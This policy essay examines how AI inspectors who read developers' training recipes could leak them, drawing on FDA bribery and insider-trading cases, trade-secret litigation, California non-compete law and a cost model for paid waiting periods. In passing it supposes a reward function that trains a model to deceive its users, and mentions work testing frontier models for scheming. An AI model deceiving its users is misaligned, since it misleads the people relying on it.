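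The clause is narrow in another way, because it protects only a "method or process". Ropes & Gray explains that courts applying the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, define a trade secret as something directly related to production. In 1990 a federal appeals court declined to broaden that definition. A developer's reward functions and order of training steps would probably fit it, since the developer uses them to make its product. A list of ideas the developer tried at full scale and abandoned fits less well, though a rival would want that too. A law for AI inspectors that borrowed the wording of 331(j) should therefore explicitly name failed experiments.

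Congress also restricted how the FDA may share these secrets with foreign regulators. Under a provision reproduced by GovInfo, the agency may share them by written agreement only if the US health secretary has certified that the foreign government has the authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets. Nobody below the FDA commissioner may make that certification. The British and American AI institutes have both tested OpenAI's models. A similar certification would be a sensible condition if either wanted to pass on what it had learned about a developer's training.

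FDA staff must also follow the general federal rules on owning shares and negotiating for jobs, but those rules would not stop a reviewer with no shares and no job offer from copying a file.

### The official who sold files on 25 drugs

At least one FDA employee passed competitors' secrets to a drug company. Jan Sturm was a consumer safety officer in the division that reviewed generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name medicines. In 1986 he told Raju Vegesna, president of the generics company American Therapeutics, why approval of its version of an antidepressant had stalled, and he helped speed up the approval. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *GENERIC PROBE* reports that Vegesna paid him $20,000.

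Vegesna then offered Sturm $20,000 a year to stay at the FDA and look after the company's applications. Sturm declined, but before leaving in April 1987 he agreed to gather information from the agency's files on the formulations of 25 brand-name drugs coming off patent and the methods used to analyse them. Vegesna was to pay $10,000 at once and another $30,000 to $40,000 if he found the information useful. He paid only the $10,000, saying the information was not useful.

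Vegesna had an obvious reason to say so. Pink Sheet reported that prosecutors, in a memorandum for his sentencing, pointed out that American Therapeutics had won approval for some of the same drugs. That does not prove the files helped, because the company could have worked out its own formulations and was also paying other officials for favours. The case is good evidence that an inspector will sell a recipe and that a competitor will pay for one, but poor evidence of how much the buyer gains.

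Sturm's main defence was that he already knew he was leaving when he took the money, so he would never have to return the favour. He went to Quad, another generics company. His defence points to a risk for inspectorates, since someone who has decided to leave has less to lose at the agency and can still open its files. KPMG's sources at the audit regulator were also hoping for new jobs, but at the firm that wanted the secrets. Sturm sold secrets about one set of companies to a second company while on his way to a third. A rule that cuts off an inspector's access only to a prospective employer's material would not have stopped him. An AI inspectorate should withdraw access to every developer's recipe as soon as an inspector resigns or begins talks with anyone in the industry.

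#### Penalties for the seller and the buyer

Sturm pleaded guilty to accepting an illegal gratuity, which carried a maximum sentence of two years. According to Pink Sheet, the judge gave him 60 days of work release, a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 200 hours of community service. He had cooperated extensively and supplied much of the evidence against Vegesna, who went to prison for two years and paid a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors said Vegesna had paid more than $60,000 to four FDA employees. Two other employees had refused his money.

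Both convictions were based on payments, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the files contained trade secrets or that anyone had benefited from them. A law on AI inspection could gain the same advantage by making it a crime for a developer to offer an inspector money or a job in return for information about a rival, even if the inspector delivers nothing useful.

The FDA can also debar people from the drug industry, a penalty that fits the temptation better than 60 days of work release. In 1994 it permanently barred David Brancato, a former FDA chemist who had admitted taking a bribe, from providing services "in any capacity" to any company with an approved or pending drug application. Retraction Watch's *Former FDA chemist who admitted taking bribe wins back right to work* (2015) reports that the agency lifted the ban more than 20 years later because he had helped it prosecute others.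 Also in 1994, the FDA debarred another former FDA chemist, Walter Kletch, who had been convicted of accepting two $500 gift certificates (FDA, 1994).

A similar ban would be a strong deterrent for AI inspectors, since it would shut them out of the best-paid jobs in their field. Unlike a cooling-off period, it would not restrict honest inspectors. But the FDA imposed these bans after convictions, and prosecutors would rarely win a conviction against a former inspector who had used only what they remembered. A ban would therefore deter people like Sturm, who sell files, much more than people who let a useful idea slip out in a meeting.

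### Cheng Yi Liang's share trading

The FDA's best-known insider trader is Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist who had worked there since 1996 in an office that assessed the quality of new drugs. His job gave him access to DARRTS, a password-protected database that tracks each application through the approval process. From about July 2006 until March 2011, he used it to check the progress of drugs under review and traded the companies' shares before the FDA announced its decisions.

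When it announced its civil case, the SEC (2011) said that Liang had traded ahead of at least 27 announcements about 19 companies. He bought shares before 19 favourable decisions, bet on a price fall before six unfavourable ones, and sold shares he already held before two more. He used seven brokerage accounts, none in his own name, including one that belonged to his 84-year-old mother, who lived in China.

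Investigators caught Liang by recording his computer screen. The health department's inspector general installed the recording software on 6 January 2011, according to the Justice Department's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*. On 18 January it captured Liang reading an internal recommendation to approve Viibryd, an antidepressant made by Clinical Data. Within minutes, accounts he controlled bought 4,875 of the company's shares, and they eventually held almost 49,000. The FDA announced the approval after the markets closed on Friday 21 January. On Monday the share price rose by more than 67%, and Liang sold all the shares in less than 15 minutes for a profit of about $380,000.

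He pleaded guilty that October to securities fraud and making false statements. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, and he had to forfeit $3.7 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012). Prosecutors had also charged his son but later dropped the charges, BioSpace's *Former FDA Chemist Gets 5 Years for Insider Trading* reports.

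The FDA's financial checks did not stop Liang. Every year he had to declare investments worth more than $1,000 and sources of income above $200, and every year he left out the trading. His 2010 form omitted about $1.04 million. Declarations of interests mainly help honest people notice a conflict, so an inspectorate also needs evidence that does not come from the inspector. The best evidence against Liang was the match between what he read and what he bought minutes later. An inspector who reuses a training recipe leaves nothing like a brokerage record, so file access logs could show that the inspector opened the recipe but not that they reused it.

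Section 331(j) would have been little use against Liang, because a pending approval is not a method or process. Securities fraud carried a far heavier penalty anyway, up to 20 years in prison. So Liang, a chemist who traded on approval decisions, got five years, while Sturm, an official who sold formulas to a competitor, never went to an ordinary prison. The comparison is rough, since Liang made more than a hundred times as much money and Sturm had cooperated. Still, owners of secret formulas might reasonably think the law protected investors better than it protected them.

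AI inspectors will also learn things that move markets. An inspector who learned that a developer's largest training run had failed could bet against the shares of its chip supplier or cloud provider. A ban on owning shares in the inspected company would not cover that trade, so an inspectorate should extend the ban to the developer's listed partners and main suppliers. METR already warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may know something relevant from work, and an inspectorate could forbid such forecasting.

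### Secrets that reach former staff through their friends

Former officials can also obtain secrets newer than any they saw on the job. Gordon Johnston spent a dozen years at the FDA and became deputy director of its Office of Generic Drugs. He helped the office carry out reforms after the bribery scandal in which Sturm was convicted, according to HBW Insight (2016). He then joined a trade association for generics companies, where he stayed in close touch with his old colleagues.

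He was also secretly working as a consultant to a hedge fund. The SEC alleged that he got confidential information from FDA staff about pending approvals of generic enoxaparin, a drug that helps prevent blood clots (*Hedge Fund Managers and Former Government Official Charged*, 2016). One source was a close friend he had mentored at the agency. A fund manager allegedly used the tips to make nearly $32 million for his funds. Johnston pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud. In a settlement announced by the SEC (2016), he agreed to give up the money he had earned from the consultancy, about $108,000, with interest.

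A cooling-off period would have done little to prevent this. Johnston relied on current information from friends at the FDA rather than on what he remembered from working there, and their trust in him could easily outlast a wait of a year or two. A friendly question about how an application is going can look harmless, and the FDA employee who answered one reportedly did not know that a hedge fund was waiting for the reply.

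The danger is at least as great in AI, where evaluators, regulators and developers' staff often know each other well. An inspectorate should tell its staff to treat a former colleague, however senior, as they would any other outsider. It could adapt METR's mock questioning by having a friend rather than a stranger ask the awkward question. Former inspectors should also have to tell old colleagues whom they now work for, including any consultancies, before discussing work with them.

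### Leaks by the agency itself

The FDA has exposed a company's trade secrets without any employee acting dishonestly. After Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals applied for approval of Unithroid, a thyroid drug, the FDA posted trade secrets from the application on its website. According to the appeal judges' opinion, published by Leagle, the agency had also extended a deadline, which let the company's competitors keep selling their unapproved versions for another three years.

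internetcases' *Drug company can sue FDA for posting trade secrets online*, a lawyer's summary of the ruling, describes the posting as an accident that exposed information about how the company made the drug. A lower court had dismissed the company's claims for compensation. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision and let the company sue. It did not decide that the government owed anything, but the ruling improves a developer's position if an institute such as CAISI carelessly published part of its recipe. METR's misfiled data in 2026 shows how easily such an accident could happen.

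A company has a weaker claim over details that the regulator supplied. In 2023 Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued the FDA for allegedly passing confidential manufacturing information about two of its drugs to companies developing generic copies. Vanda argued that the government had taken its property without paying for it. The dispute was partly about dissolution rates, which specify how quickly a pill must dissolve. The FDA had rejected Vanda's proposed rates and suggested others, which were then approved. In January 2025 the US Court of Federal Claims ruled against Vanda because the information had come from the FDA, according to BioSpace's *Vanda Loses Confidentiality Complaint Over FDA's Talks With Generics Developers*. Vanda's lawyer said the company planned to appeal.

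The same question will arise whenever an AI inspector suggests how to fix a problem. Suppose an inspector finds that a reward function encourages a model to deceive its users and suggests a correction, which the developer adopts. A year later, the inspector finds the same fault at a competitor and suggests the same correction. On the reasoning in Vanda's case, the first developer would have little to complain about, and the public would benefit from two safer models. But the suggestion could reveal that the first developer had the same problem. Access agreements should specify who owns the corrections an inspector proposes and let inspectors reuse them without saying where they came from.

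### Counts of where reviewers go

In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Bien and Prasad traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Fifteen of them, or 27%, later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to a review of the evidence, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. If some of the 55 were still at the FDA, the share among those who had left was higher.

The FDA also takes advice from outside doctors before it approves drugs. A 2018 investigation published in *Science*, cited in the same review, found that 66 of 107 such doctors had received payments from drug companies. The review describes this as after-the-fact compensation, which critics call a "pay-later" conflict. Vetting advisers in advance can miss these conflicts, because there may be nothing to declare until the advice has been given. The EU's scientific panel on AI asks applicants about the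 previous five years, so its vetting would also miss a developer hiring a member as a consultant soon after their term. Requiring experts to report new income from developers for a few years afterwards would at least reveal such payments.

These counts of jobs and payments cannot show whether a reviewer favoured a future employer or took secrets along. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* suggests that the hope of a job biases FDA staff, which is plausible, but research on SEC lawyers found that those who left for private firms had mostly been tougher than their colleagues. *The Political Sociology of NICE* (2025), a study of the UK body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, accepts that neither a move to industry nor a financial conflict necessarily means that someone behaved improperly, and it leaves individuals unnamed. But under the theories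 it examines, the more such moves there are across a whole system, the more likely it is that industry has captured the regulator.

There is much less evidence about leaks. *Corporate practices and health* argues that companies gain a competitive advantage when former regulators bring them confidential information. Its example is the European Medicines Agency, where several senior officials, including a director, came from the drug industry or later joined it. But the concerns it reports were about leniency, specifically whether those officials could be objective on matters such as public access to clinical trial data. The example does not include a secret that reached a competitor.

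*Rethinking revolving door research*, a review published in January 2026, points out that the press concentrates on senior figures, although moves are more common lower in the bureaucracy. In AI inspection, a junior evaluator who spent two months reading reward functions may know more that is valuable to a rival than the institute's director does. An inspectorate could publish the next employer of everyone who leaves, whatever their grade, and keep a confidential record of which training recipes each of them had read. If a developer later suspected a leak, investigators could use these records to see who had read the recipe and where they went next.

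### Why a drug secret is harder to reuse than a training recipe

Several features of the drug business make the FDA's experience less reassuring for AI than the large number of reviewers moving to industry might suggest.

Patents are the most important. A patent can stop competitors from selling a copy of a drug for years, even if they know exactly how to make it, so a stolen process may be worthless until the patent expires. Vegesna asked about drugs that were coming off patent, whose formulas would soon be useful to him. Patents offer much less protection for a training recipe. A developer would have to publish a reward function to patent it, and would then be unlikely to notice a rival using it inside a private data centre.

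A drug company that copied a rival's manufacturing process would have to describe it to the FDA, which has the original on file. An AI developer that copies a rival's training recipe doesn't have to show it to anyone. If inspections were compulsory, inspectors who had read several developers' recipes might recognise a stolen one. They could not warn the victim without revealing something about how its rival trains models, so the law should let them report the match to a court or prosecutor instead.

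What a reviewer can remember also matters less for drugs than for AI. A manufacturing process depends on exact quantities, temperatures and tolerances that few people could recite, and Sturm's customer paid to see the actual files. But much of what is valuable in an AI training recipe can be stated in a sentence, such as which kind of environment taught a model to recover from its mistakes. A former drug reviewer's most transferable knowledge is probably how the FDA judges applications. Companies will pay well for that, and it need not include anyone's trade secrets. Until AI has an established approval process, a former AI inspector has little comparable knowledge to sell, so what they saw at other developers would make up more of their value to a new employer.

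AI developers may have one advantage over drug companies, which is that their secrets become obsolete sooner. Drug secrets can last for a very long time. A company can mark records as confidential when it sends them to the FDA, but the marking expires after ten years, and at least one court has taken this to mean that the public could then obtain the records, according to the law firm Finnegan (2022). A reviewer who waited a year before joining a competitor would still know plenty of secrets with most of a decade left. If open-source developers are only several months behind the frontier, a year's wait would make much more of an AI inspector's knowledge obsolete. A cooling-off period is therefore a better remedy for training recipes than for drug formulas. AI developers also need it more, because they lack the patents and approval process that make a stolen drug formula hard to use.

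## Inspectors who move to a competitor: trade-secret law, non-compete bans and waiting periods

A waiting period suits training recipes better than drug formulas, but someone must have the power to impose it. A contract probably can't do so in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based. Without a waiting period, a developer has to rely on trade-secret law after an inspector has moved, and that law works much better against copied files than against what the inspector remembers.

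### People who have already moved

Several people have moved between organizations that test AI models and companies that build them. These moves suggest which jobs a waiting period would have to cover, though they are not evidence of leaks.

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. She oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and she left in February 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. A director does not necessarily read everything her testers read, and her new title does not suggest that she trains models. Her move therefore raises a question about leniency toward a company her institute dealt with, more than about leaked secrets.

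Tomek Korbak was one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. According to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he worked on training models to be honest at Anthropic, then on safety research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then at OpenAI (MATS's *Tomek Korbak*). He learned what he knew of Anthropic's training as an employee, so a rule covering only what people see as inspectors would have missed it. But his time at the institute worked as a kind of waiting period between his jobs at the two companies.

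Mikita Balesni, another of the three, was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he worked on testing frontier models for scheming. A rule that covered only government staff would not have applied to his move to OpenAI.

Paul Christiano holds a government post and a developer's board seat at the same time. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models at the US institute. In September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its non-profit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. It announced the appointment while he was still a senior adviser at CAISI and said he would recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

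That broad recusal prevents him from judging OpenAI for the government and from learning new secrets about its rivals through evaluations, but it does not affect what he remembers from earlier evaluations. The risk is smaller than it would be with an engineer, because his committee oversees safety and does not design training runs.

People also move from developers to inspecting bodies. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK institute, and in *Why I joined AISI* he encourages other technical people to follow. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. Some of these staff will presumably want to return to developers.

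### What a developer must prove in a civil suit

A developer that suspects a leak can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of articles by a Boston law firm, sets out what the owner has to prove:

1. The information was a trade secret.
2. The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means.

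An orderly inspection helps with the first two. Courts increasingly expect a developer to identify its secret with "sufficient particularity", and a log of the files an inspector opened would narrow the list of possible secrets. Letting only a few people see a reward function, under NDAs and in a monitored room, is also a reasonable way to protect it. The developer still could not claim everything the inspector saw, because methods generally known in the field do not qualify as trade secrets.

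The third requirement is harder to meet, because the developer gave the inspector permission to read the recipe. But the Act covers anyone who uses or discloses a secret in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. Each inspector should therefore sign a personal agreement that covers use as well as disclosure. If only the evaluating organisation signs, a departed inspector can also argue in court that they owed no personal duty.

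#### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over departures to OpenAI. Eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded all of the company's source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code to his own device. OpenAI answered that Fraiture had deleted the material before joining.

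In a separate case against Li, xAI quickly won a temporary restraining order. It barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer before Li started.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI amended its complaint, but she dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without leave to refile (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

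The second attempt relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown he disclosed trade secrets in it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). She also reasoned that asking a new hire to discuss past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

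That reasoning is fair to employers, but it causes a problem when the candidate is an inspector. Asked "tell us about your last project", an engineer can usually describe published work or general skills, but an inspector's answer might reveal a competitor's reward functions, even if the interviewer isn't seeking confidential information. An inspectorate could give departing staff an approved description of their work to use in interviews, much as METR gives its staff standard replies to sensitive questions.

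xAI's early success against Li also weakened its later case. Beck Reed Riden points out that because he never worked at OpenAI, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took. Most developers would accept that trade, since keeping a secret is worth more than suing over its loss.

A developer would struggle to get the same order against an inspector who had taken no files. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge needs evidence of threatened misappropriation to restrict someone's new job, and cannot do so merely because of what that person knows. Many jurisdictions also let an owner argue "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a former employee in a similar new role will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California rejects the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeal court reasoned that it would in effect turn employment agreements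 into non-compete agreements.

#### Why remembered know-how is so hard to prove

Trade-secret owners can seldom see inside a competitor, so they look for outward signs that it is using their secrets. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and a colleague of copying source code for a competitor, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee's last day at WeRide, which WeRide's expert called impossible without the code. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code would need it. The court found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction.

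The same reasoning would rarely work for an AI training method. AI companies often release models with new abilities, so a sudden improvement after an inspector joined one would hardly stand out. The inspector's suggestion might also help the company avoid three failed training runs without giving its model any ability that outsiders would notice.

Beck Reed Riden attributes much of the difficulty to the opacity of AI models, which even their builders do not fully understand. That opacity makes it hard to trace a stolen file's effect on a finished model, but it matters less for a recipe. Environments and reward functions are ordinary code, and an expert with access to the rival's records could compare its code with the developer's. But the developer can get that access only at the discovery stage of a lawsuit, and a judge will dismiss the suit before then unless the complaint already supports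 a plausible inference of misappropriation.

Even with full access, a comparison might not prove much about whether the rival used something an inspector remembered, because the rival's engineers would have written their own code and tuned their own settings. If the rival decided not to try an idea, there would be no code to compare.

In another case, *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a court let a claim proceed because a competitor's software had the same odd bugs as the original. A developer could similarly add a few harmless oddities as markers to the files it shows inspectors, using different ones for each inspector. If a marker appeared at a rival, it would suggest that someone had copied the file, and indicate which inspector had read that version. The inspectorate would have to know about the markers in advance, or it might mistake one for a finding. The markers would not help detect an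 inspector who remembers only the main idea.

### Criminal charges and the Linwei Ding case

Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 1832, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. They must also prove that the defendant stole or improperly obtained it, knew it was proprietary, intended it to benefit someone other than its owner and knew the owner would be harmed.

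Linwei Ding's case helps show what a conviction takes. He was a Google software engineer with access to the designs of the company's AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. By then he had founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that one of that company's documents cited experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it".

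In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding had that intent or knowledge when he copied the files. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, with two years of supervised release. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

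The sentence was short for such a deliberate theft, but the judge had already exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). If a recipe were worth $100 million to its owner, that would cover about 0.2% of the loss. Xiaorong You, a chemist, got a much longer sentence of 14 years for stealing formulas for coatings, but a jury had also convicted her of economic espionage.

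An inspector who copied a developer's files to a personal account would face the same law as Ding, and the evidence would look similar. An inspector who relied on memory would be much harder to prosecute. The inspector had permission to read the recipe, so prosecutors could not easily argue that it was stolen. The statute also covers communicating a secret without authorisation, but the government would have to prove what the inspector told a new employer and that the inspector meant to pass on a secret, not just give good advice.

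A criminal investigation can slow the developer's own case. The day before xAI sued Li, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room. When xAI then asked Li which devices and accounts held its data, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The judge let him do so question by question. A developer may therefore fail to learn where its secret has gone, which it urgently needs to know to stop the leak from spreading.

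### Disclosures that a secrecy duty cannot forbid

No NDA should stop an inspector from reporting a crime, and US trade-secret law already protects such reports. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same protection covers disclosing a secret in a court filing made under seal.

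Suppose an inspector finds an undisclosed environment that trains a model to act over a hundred steps, in breach of a no-agents rule. The inspector could take the reward function to a state attorney general without facing a trade-secret claim. That protection would not cover giving it to a journalist or posting it online.

The exception applies only to suspected violations of law, which limits its value under the voluntary arrangements of 2026. If a developer broke a promise in a blog post, an inspector might struggle to say which law it had violated. Statutes that require developers to publish safety frameworks, such as the one in Illinois, will help if breaking the published promise is illegal. Access agreements could go further and let inspectors confidentially report any serious breach of the developer's safety commitments to a named government body.

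Section 1833 also refers only to trade-secret law, so a developer could try to sue for breach of contract instead. An inspector's NDA should therefore explicitly permit any report that section 1833 protects. This would do very little harm to an honest developer, because the official who receives the report normally has a duty of secrecy too.

An employer can still retaliate against someone who is protected from a trade-secret suit. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Even if he wins, an outside inspector could be in a weaker position, because the developer doesn't employ the inspector and can decline to invite the inspector's organisation back.

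Developers could also use a leak claim to punish an inspector for an unwelcome report. OpenAI accused xAI of suing in bad faith, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees if it finds the claim was made in bad faith. But such awards are rare, and they come at the end of a case that an individual inspector may be unable to afford. An inspectorate should pay for its staff's defence unless a court finds that they leaked.

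### Why a contractual waiting period may be void in California

A developer that writes a twelve-month cooling-off period into an inspector's contract may be unable to enforce it in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell or leave a business they own, so they would not normally cover a salaried inspector.

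California's ban on non-compete clauses applies in much the same way whether the developer or the evaluating organisation writes the clause, because either way it keeps a person from taking a lawful job. A section of state law in force since 2024 makes void non-compete agreements unenforceable regardless of where and when people signed them, so signing the contract elsewhere is not a reliable way round the ban. English courts can enforce a reasonable non-compete agreement, so an evaluator in London might have to honour a waiting period that a colleague in San Francisco could ignore.

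Restrictions that apply only while someone holds the job are safer because they do not keep anyone from a later job. One example is the ban on working for two developers at once, which came up in the October contract talks.

Developers could not safely solve the problem by agreeing among themselves not to hire former inspectors. They would risk breaking antitrust law, and the agreement would give the inspected companies collective control over inspectors' careers.

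#### What a statute could do

A legislature can create the waiting period by law. California could add an exception to its non-compete ban, or Congress could pass a federal rule that overrides it. The law could be much narrower than an ordinary non-compete agreement. It might apply only to inspectors who had read a training recipe, and bar them only from work on training models or advising people who do. A former inspector could immediately join a rival's legal or policy team, and Kelly's job at Anthropic would probably be allowed.

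A narrow rule that limits only what a former inspector works on is harder to enforce, because colleagues in different departments talk to each other. The rule could require the hiring company to certify what the person is working on, with a fine if the certificate is false. Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley similarly puts the consequence of an auditor's early move on a firm. The rule should cover jobs at the inspected developer as well as at its competitors, to guard against lenient inspections as well as leaks.

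### How much a waiting period protects

If an inspector's knowledge loses half its value every *h* months, a waiting period of *T* months leaves 2^(−T/h) of the original value. Nobody has measured *h* for training recipes, so the values below are illustrative. A half-life of four months would fit a field in which competitors rediscover methods quickly, and 24 months might fit knowledge of which expensive experiments failed.

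| Half-life of the knowledge | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

A one-year bar therefore protects secrets very well if they age quickly, but rather poorly if they don't. Most inspectors would know secrets of both kinds. If what they remember were split equally by value between secrets with a half-life of four months and secrets with a half-life of 24 months, about 42% of the value would remain after a year, most of it in the slower-aging secrets. Developers that want to rely on waiting periods should try to keep inspectors away from records of failed experiments, unless the inspection needs them.

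The waiting period should run from the last day an inspector could open confidential files, because their knowledge starts going out of date then. An inspector who works only on public models for the six months before leaving has already served half of a one-year wait. An inspectorate could offer this reassignment to anyone thinking of leaving, and would still get useful work for the salary.

#### The cost of paid leave

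Paid leave is the other substitute for a non-compete agreement. The inspector stays on the payroll after giving notice but does no sensitive work and cannot start elsewhere. In California the inspector could still resign and join a rival, so the arrangement works only if the leave is attractive enough to accept. A bonus that an inspector forfeits by joining a competitor may also be risky, because a court might treat it as a non-compete agreement.

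Whether leave is worth the money depends on the chance of a leak as well as the half-life. Let *L* be the expected loss if the inspector joined a rival immediately, and *c* the monthly cost of leave. Each further month is worth buying while it reduces the expected loss by more than *c*. That gives a best length of

T = h × log₂(L × ln 2 / (h × c)),

or no leave at all if the result is negative.

Suppose an inspector earns $300,000 a year, so *c* is $25,000. Suppose that misuse of what they know would cost the developer $100 million, and that one inspector in a hundred would misuse it, so *L* is $1 million. The salary, the cost of misuse and the misuse rate are all assumptions.

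| Half-life | Best length of leave | Cost of leave | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11 months | $279,000 | $144,000 |
| 12 months | 14.5 months | $362,000 | $433,000 |
| 24 months | 5 months | $125,000 | $866,000 |

If the secrets have a four-month half-life, paid leave cuts the combined cost from $1 million to about $424,000. If they have a 24-month half-life, it saves less than $10,000, because the secrets age so little during each month of leave. So longer-lived secrets do not always justify longer leave, and beyond some point the money is better spent on limiting what each inspector sees.

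The result also depends on how honest inspectors are. If only one in a thousand would misuse the knowledge, *L* falls to $100,000 and no amount of paid leave is worth its cost at any of these half-lives. That figure may well be right for someone who has read a handful of environments. A year's paid leave makes most sense for the few people who have seen a whole recipe, especially those who have seen more than one developer's.

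For a team of six, the size of METR's group at Anthropic, a year of leave for everyone would cost $1.8 million at the assumed salary. METR could pay that once out of its recent funding, but regular turnover would make it a heavy expense. The developer gains most from the wait and could easily afford it, but inspectors who expect a year's pay from the company they are inspecting have a new reason not to offend it. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund run by a separate body, would avoid this conflict of interest. It would also fit METR's refusal to take money from AI companies better than a direct payment would.

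#### The effect on recruitment

Leave at full salary can still be expensive for the inspector. If a developer would pay $600,000, a year's wait at $300,000 costs the inspector $300,000 in lost earnings, equivalent to a pay cut of $100,000 a year over a three-year stint. The inspectorate could make up for this by paying $375,000 from the start. The inspector would then earn an extra $225,000 over the three years and lose $225,000 during the wait. An unpaid ban would cost the inspector the whole $600,000, which few mid-career people could accept.

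Besides any lost income, a researcher who spends a year away from frontier work loses some of the expertise that makes them employable, because it goes out of date just as the secrets they hold do. An evaluator who intends to stay in evaluation gives up very little, but a young engineer who sees inspection as a route into a leading laboratory might apply directly to the laboratory instead. An inspectorate may accept losing some of those applicants, but it needs people with recent experience training AI models, and many of them will want to return to that work. It can probably ask no more of them than a short, paid waiting period that covers only training work.
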